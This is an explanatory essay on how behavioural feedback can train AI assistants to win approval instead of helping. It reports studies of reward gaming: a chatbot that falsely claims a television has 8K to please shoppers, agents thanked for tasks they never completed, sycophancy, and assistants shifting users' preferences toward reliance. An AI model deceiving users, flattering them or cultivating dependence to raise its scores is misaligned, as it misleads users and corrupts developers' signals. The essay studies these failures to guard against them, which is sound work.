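Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked developers' work through to the software released to users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install. They made about twice as many commits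 per release.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but their total use in the first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a small audience. This could mean that many of the extra apps were poor or that people need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases mainly to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. The gap shows that a company can't assume that more accepted code means more useful software, but it isn't evidence that the code was bad.

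### When users stop reading the code

A kept edit is evidence of quality only if somebody would have removed a bad one. Let *b* be the share of edits that contain a fault, and *n* the probability that someone notices and fixes a fault before the developer measures persistence. If people change code only to fix faults, then:

Share of edits kept = 1 − bn

This is the same relationship as in the example of two models with different acceptance rates, except that people have more time to find the fault. If 20% of edits are faulty and people fix half of those in time, 90% of edits persist. That share rises to 92% if only 16% of edits are faulty, or if 20% are still faulty but people fix only 40% of them. Either change would be a relative increase of about 2.2%, close to the one Cursor reported.

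Dissatisfied follow-ups wouldn't show which had happened, because users who don't notice a fault don't complain about it either, so both of Cursor's signals would improve. Random assignment in an A/B test partly protects against this, since a general decline in reading affects both versions equally. But the comparison would still mislead if the new version caused people to read less, for example by making larger edits or describing them more confidently.

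The training signal also weakens when users in general read less of the code, because they miss more errors and fixing those errors then raises the score less. The same is true of the acceptance rate. The signal would weaken further if programmers lost the skill to find faults, or if they left doubtful edits in place because later code depends on them.

People do seem to be reading less in some places. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that got a written human comment was half as large. In projects that sometimes merge pull requests without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, as did 41% of their restructured code and 25% of their bug fixes. Between 8% and 14% of people's pull requests went unreviewed for every type of change.

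This doesn't prove that people rely on agents too much, because the differences between types of change suggest that projects save their attention for riskier ones, which is sensible. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and received about 9% more comments. In open-source AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the share of pull requests people reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Cursor also reports that agents' code is accepted more often by more experienced developers, who should be better at spotting faults. None of these studies measured whether reading less caused more faulty code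 to persist.

### What carries over to other work

Code can crash, fail a test or produce an error report even when nobody reads it. These failures limit the gap between what users keep and what is good, and few other kinds of work have an equivalent check.

| Feature of coding | Writing | Advice | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can test the result | Spelling and length, but not whether the text is persuasive | No | Calculations and whether a source exists, but not whether the conclusion follows |
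| The product can see what users keep | Yes, in a document editor | Rarely | While the work stays in the same workspace |
| Users can undo a mistake | Until they send or publish the text | Often not | Until someone acts on the findings |
| Some failures are obvious without checking | Rarely | Only from later events | Rarely |

Writing is most like coding while the user is still working on a draft. An assistant built into a document editor can record which sentences the user deletes or rewrites before she sends an email. Once she sends it, the text can't change, so the developer learns nothing more from its persistence. If the Claude users who regretted sending its drafts had sent them unedited, every word would have counted as kept.

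Advice may leave users nothing to keep or undo. If a club treasurer follows an assistant's advice in a quarrel with the club's chair and later regrets it, the closest she can come to reverting it is to apologize to the chair, and the assistant's developer is unlikely to see that.

Software can check some research, as it can check code, by rerunning a calculation or looking up a citation. Without such a check, false claims can persist until someone looks into them. The invented cases in the New York trademark brief were not caught until after the lawyer had filed it.

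## How can feedback be made to reward quality?

Users usually react to an answer before they know how it turned out, so one remedy is to ask them later. The lawyer in the trademark dispute, for example, would probably have rated his AI reviews differently after the judge read the brief. Developers can also be more selective about which reactions they learn from, or limit how strongly those reactions shape the model. But finding out what users can still do by themselves requires testing them without the assistant.

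### Asking once the outcome is known

Three weeks after the treasurer copied her formula, the assistant could ask her whether the totals had been right. Feeds already survey some users, but about posts or videos they have just seen. Suppose 5% of users of an assistant's current version would report that an answer had caused a problem, compared with 7% for a new version. The developer would need about 2,200 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in ten replied, that would take 22,000 invitations per version, a small number for a product with a billion users.

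A survey like this would still miss harm that users haven't noticed. The Turkish students who practised with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and they might have said the same in a later survey.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to get the benefit of hindsight without the wait. RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In their main example, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see the specifications of three televisions, but she can't, and none of them has 8K. If the chatbot claims that one does, she will probably end the conversation pleased. Training with RLHS works as follows:

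1. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding out that her television doesn't have 8K.
3. An evaluator who has seen the outcomes compares two conversations and chooses the one that served the shopper better.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, using reinforcement learning or DPO.

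The simulator doesn't see what the chatbot told the shopper. This gives two ways to value a conversation:

Value in foresight = expected benefit, given what the shopper believes after the conversation

Value in hindsight = expected benefit, given what the simulator predicts without seeing the conversation

Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the false claim leaves the shopper 90% sure that the television has 8K, her expected benefit from buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. In hindsight, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0.

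Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because what the chatbot tells the shopper can't influence those mistakes. This approach removes the reward for persuading people, but the chatbot can still be rewarded for errors that the simulator shares. If the simulator also treated the treasurer's formula as including March, the formula would pass.

They then tested two chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. One had learned from immediate feedback and the other from simulated hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then found out whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

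| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the item) | 64% | 23% |

A developer comparing end-of-conversation ratings would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that left them worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

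The scenarios suited the method unusually well because each participant had a fixed requirement, a table held the right answer, and the outcome appeared within minutes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. To penalise the loss of the treasurer's skill, a simulator would have to predict how much she would forget over a year of using the assistant, and there is little data to support such a prediction.

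### Ignoring unclear reactions

If asking later isn't practical, a developer can discard reactions that reveal little about the result. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small language models that worked during simulated days and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In most of the experiments, the model shopped for simulated users in an online store. From the third experiment on, some of these users thanked the model warmly for trying even though it had bought nothing.

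The judge was a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but never saw the result. It didn't change during the experiment, so the shopping model couldn't influence how it was judged. One version scored every reaction. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. On the same recorded reactions, the share of polite complaints and give-ups that the judge mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%.

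With the stricter judge, four of five shopping models scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, up from about 13 at the start. The fifth fell to zero after learning on the first night from a single attempt in which it politely gave up. Models trained on the true outcome scored about 63. By day 60 the other four models trained with the judge had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true outcomes.

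A judge's small error rate can matter a lot while a model still fails often. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of successful attempts and 1% of failed ones, and the model trains on those it accepts. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, about 6% of the attempts it trains on are failures. If it succeeds only 15% of the time, about 36% are failures, because there are many more failed attempts for the judge to wrongly accept.

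A judge of this kind can't recover information the user never had. In Kongsilp's last experiment, the models handled customer service requests, and the simulated customers couldn't see the database where bookings changed. One customer asked to cancel all her flights and thanked the agent, though it hadn't completed the task. The judge correctly classified such thanks as approval, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the misleading thanks may account for only part of the fall. ImplicitRM's correction for missing copies has the same limit, since it estimates what users liked.

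Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only if the user could check the result. The treasurer's thanks would then count for little if she gave them as soon as she received the formula, and for more if she had first compared the totals with the bank statement. The evidence for the stricter judge is preliminary. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the judge's instructions after seeing the earlier version fail, and included an example almost identical to one of the failures. Most of what the shopping models learned was simply to complete a purchase.

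### Floors, limits and diagnosis

Developers often add several scores together, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety. A large gain in one score can then make up for a loss in another. Developers could instead set a minimum for helpfulness and improve the behavioural signal only among versions that meet it. This table compares three invented versions of an assistant.

| Version | Helpfulness | Return visits | Sum |
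|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 160 |

Adding the scores selects C, the least helpful version. A minimum helpfulness of 80 rules it out and selects B. During training, a developer can apply the same idea with an adjustable penalty:

Training score = behavioural signal + k × (helpfulness − minimum)

The developer raises *k* when helpfulness is below the minimum and lowers *k* towards zero when helpfulness is above it. In Meta's heart experiment, a minimum helpfulness score of 1.5 would have ruled out both versions trained on hearts. Cursor applies a similar rule when it checks each update before release. Neither company has published a comparison between a minimum and a weighted sum.

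A minimum also doesn't prevent optimisation for reliance. If B differs from A only in offering to write the next formula, it still meets the minimum and wins on return visits. To catch this, a developer would need another minimum for how well people do without the assistant.

Limiting how strongly training pursues a signal is simpler, but it reduces the benefits too. In the invented example from the first section, training at full strength raised quality by 1/2 and unwarranted reliance by 1. If the developer multiplies the signal by a strength *s*, training ends with gains of s/2 in quality and *s* in unwarranted reliance. Halving the strength halves both, so the mix is no better. Users still gain if harm grows faster than reliance does. Suppose the net benefit is the gain in quality minus half the square of unwarranted reliance:

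Net benefit = s/2 − s²/2

At full strength the net benefit is zero, and at half strength it is 0.125. A developer can find the best strength only by measuring the harm separately. Meta's limits on win rates guarded against unreliable reward scores, not reliance.

The most cautious option is to use a signal only for diagnosis. If copying rises sharply after an update, experts can examine a sample of the copied answers and correct any problems, so the model learns from their judgement rather than from the signal. Cursor monitored how often Composer edited code and so discovered that it was asking too many questions. This approach is slow, and it fails if managers later use the same signal to choose releases, because the company is then selecting for it again.

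### Testing how assistants behave

Benchmarks can test for behaviour that encourages reliance before users react to it. *DarkBench* (2025) uses 660 prompts to test for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards what benefits a company. Its six categories include sycophancy and user retention, which covers attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend. *DarkBench* warns that its choice of patterns may reflect its authors' biases, and that someone could use the benchmark to train a model to be more manipulative.

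In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours that they think help people stay in control of their lives. They used a language model to write 500 messages for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model then started each reply at ten points and deducted points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score | Selected results |
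|---|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24% | GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1: 62 to 81% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respects an unusual preference instead of arguing for money or convenience | 42% | Meta's models 56%, Anthropic's 25% |
| Correcting misinformation | Points out a false claim the user didn't ask about | 40% | xAI's models 51% |
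| Deferring important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% | Anthropic's models 60%, OpenAI's 26%, xAI's 18% |
| Encouraging learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 34% | Claude Opus 4.1 62%, GPT-5 43% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or personal adviser | 33% | Claude 3.5 models 89 to 94%, Claude 4 models 12 to 24% |

Scores fell from Claude 3.5 to Claude 4, so newer models don't automatically do better. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

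The scores are also open to dispute. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to judge 900 of the replies. Participants often disagreed with each other, and o3 agreed with their average better than individuals did. Some users, such as experts who want a quick answer rather than a clarifying question, might reasonably prefer a model with a low score.

In the learning test, the messages typically asked for guidance without a direct answer, so a model that gave the answer was ignoring a request. The test doesn't cover the treasurer who asks for a finished formula, and it doesn't show whether anyone learned anything. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers shouldn't use the scores as training targets, and suggest randomised trials to measure the effects on people.

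### Taking the assistant away

The Turkish exam was a short version of such a trial, because students practised with an assistant and then worked without it. A developer could run a longer one before releasing a new version. Suppose the product is a spreadsheet assistant. The developer recruits 800 people who use spreadsheets at work and assigns them at random to three groups for eight weeks:

- One group uses the current version.
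- Another uses the new version.
- A third uses ordinary help pages and agrees not to use an AI assistant for spreadsheets.

Before the trial, everyone takes a test without any AI and says which spreadsheet skills they want to keep or improve. They take similar tests after four and eight weeks, and again a month after the trial ends. They are paid for correct answers, so that a low score is less likely to reflect a lack of effort. Participants in the two assistant groups also do some tasks with the assistant, where the researchers have inserted errors into a few of its answers. The researchers record:

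- the score and time on tests without the assistant
- the accuracy of work done with it
- the share of inserted errors that people accept, and of correct answers that they reject
- how well people think they did
- the signals the developer would normally use, such as copies, ratings and return visits

If 200 people in each group finish, and test scores vary as much as is plausible for a 100-point test, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between two groups. The developer should decide before the trial how it will interpret the results.

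| New version compared with the current one | Verdict |
|---|---|
| More use, more accurate work with the assistant, same score without it | In its favour |
| More use, equally accurate work with the assistant, score without it at least four points lower | Against it |
| More use, more inserted errors accepted, no gain in accuracy | Against it |
| More accurate work with the assistant, lower score without it | Depends on whether people wanted to keep the skill |

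The second result would be direct evidence of reliance optimisation. It would also show the developer which of its usual signals rose while people were losing the skill, and so which ones to distrust. The help-page group would show whether both versions erode skills compared with having no assistant, which comparing only the two versions could miss.

Eight weeks may be too short for experienced users to lose a skill, and some people in the help-page group would probably use an assistant anyway. The trial also covers only spreadsheets. A similar trial of personal advice would need other measures, such as whether people can reach a decision on their own and still agree with it a month later.

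### What companies promise and what the law forbids

Anthropic set out a standard for acceptable reliance in *Claude's Constitution*, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the company wants its models to behave and is used in training them. It says that helpfulness isn't the same as "pleasing the user", and that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Claude shouldn't encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in someone's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if she has said she wants to improve.

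By this standard, Claude can give the treasurer the finished formula unless she has asked to learn. The standard is an aim, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Anthropic's preference model, for example, didn't select against disempowering replies.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which instructs models not to be sycophantic. A section added in October 2025 discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI says that when someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of answering for them. But in the same statement, OpenAI counts return visits as a sign of usefulness.

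OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that published rules let people recognise and challenge the way an AI system treats them. This is useful, because outsiders could judge the April 2025 update to GPT-4o by OpenAI's own rule, but the rule didn't prevent the release. OpenAI has also described collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle in the spec. Such tests can show whether a model's replies encourage reliance, but not whether users come to rely on the model.

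The law mostly covers more extreme conduct. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An offer to write another formula is unlikely to qualify, even if thousands of such offers gradually caused people to lose a skill. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Like OpenAI's break reminders, this rule addresses only long sessions. Neither law requires a company to test what its users can do without the product.

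### Which reliance would people endorse?

Anthropic's standard depends on what people would endorse on reflection, which nobody can observe directly. A developer could show a sample of users what they had delegated over the past month, along with any errors, and ask whether they would do so again. Their answers would be better evidence than a thumbs-up during the conversation. But people who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's help mostly still rated those conversations favourably, so some users would endorse harmful reliance even after thinking about it.

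A further objection is that such standards are paternalistic. A busy treasurer may not want a lesson, and an assistant that insisted on teaching her would put the developer's idea of a good life ahead of hers. This is a good reason not to force explanations on users or hide answers from them, but a weaker one not to change what a developer trains for. If the developer stops rewarding return visits, the treasurer can still ask for as many finished formulas as she likes, and she loses only the extra encouragement to do so.

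The hardest problem is that an assistant can change what its users want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He values being shown them at −100 before this change and +100 after it, so whether the system should show them depends on which preferences count.

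| Preferences that count | What the system does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob starts with | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive | It accepts a harm now in return for later approval |
| Those he ends with | Converts him even if there is only one step | His original objection counts for nothing |
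| All of them, each compared with having no system | Leaves him alone | It may rule out almost any influence, including some that is helpful |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Feedback in hindsight is closest to using the preferences Bob ends with. This caused no trouble in Liang and colleagues' shopping test, where the chatbot couldn't change what participants had to buy, but it could matter a great deal for reliance. A treasurer who first wanted to learn formulas might say a year later that she was glad she hadn't bothered. She may have found better uses for her time, or the assistant may have talked her out of a goal she would otherwise have kept.

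The trial without the assistant can partly separate these explanations, because researchers ask people what they want to learn before they start. If researchers ask again at the end, they can use the help-page group to see how those wishes change without an assistant. Suppose 60% of that group still want to keep their skills, compared with 40% of those who used the new version. Then the assistant has changed what people want, though researchers can't tell from these numbers alone whether the change is bad. A cautious developer could count reliance as a benefit only if people approved of it both before and after the trial.

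Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes should count. They think AI systems may be able to make similarly acceptable compromises. Feedback can also come from checks that don't depend on anyone's preferences, such as whether the treasurer's totals match the bank statement. The assistant can't change the result of that check by changing what she wants, so this kind of feedback is much harder to corrupt.
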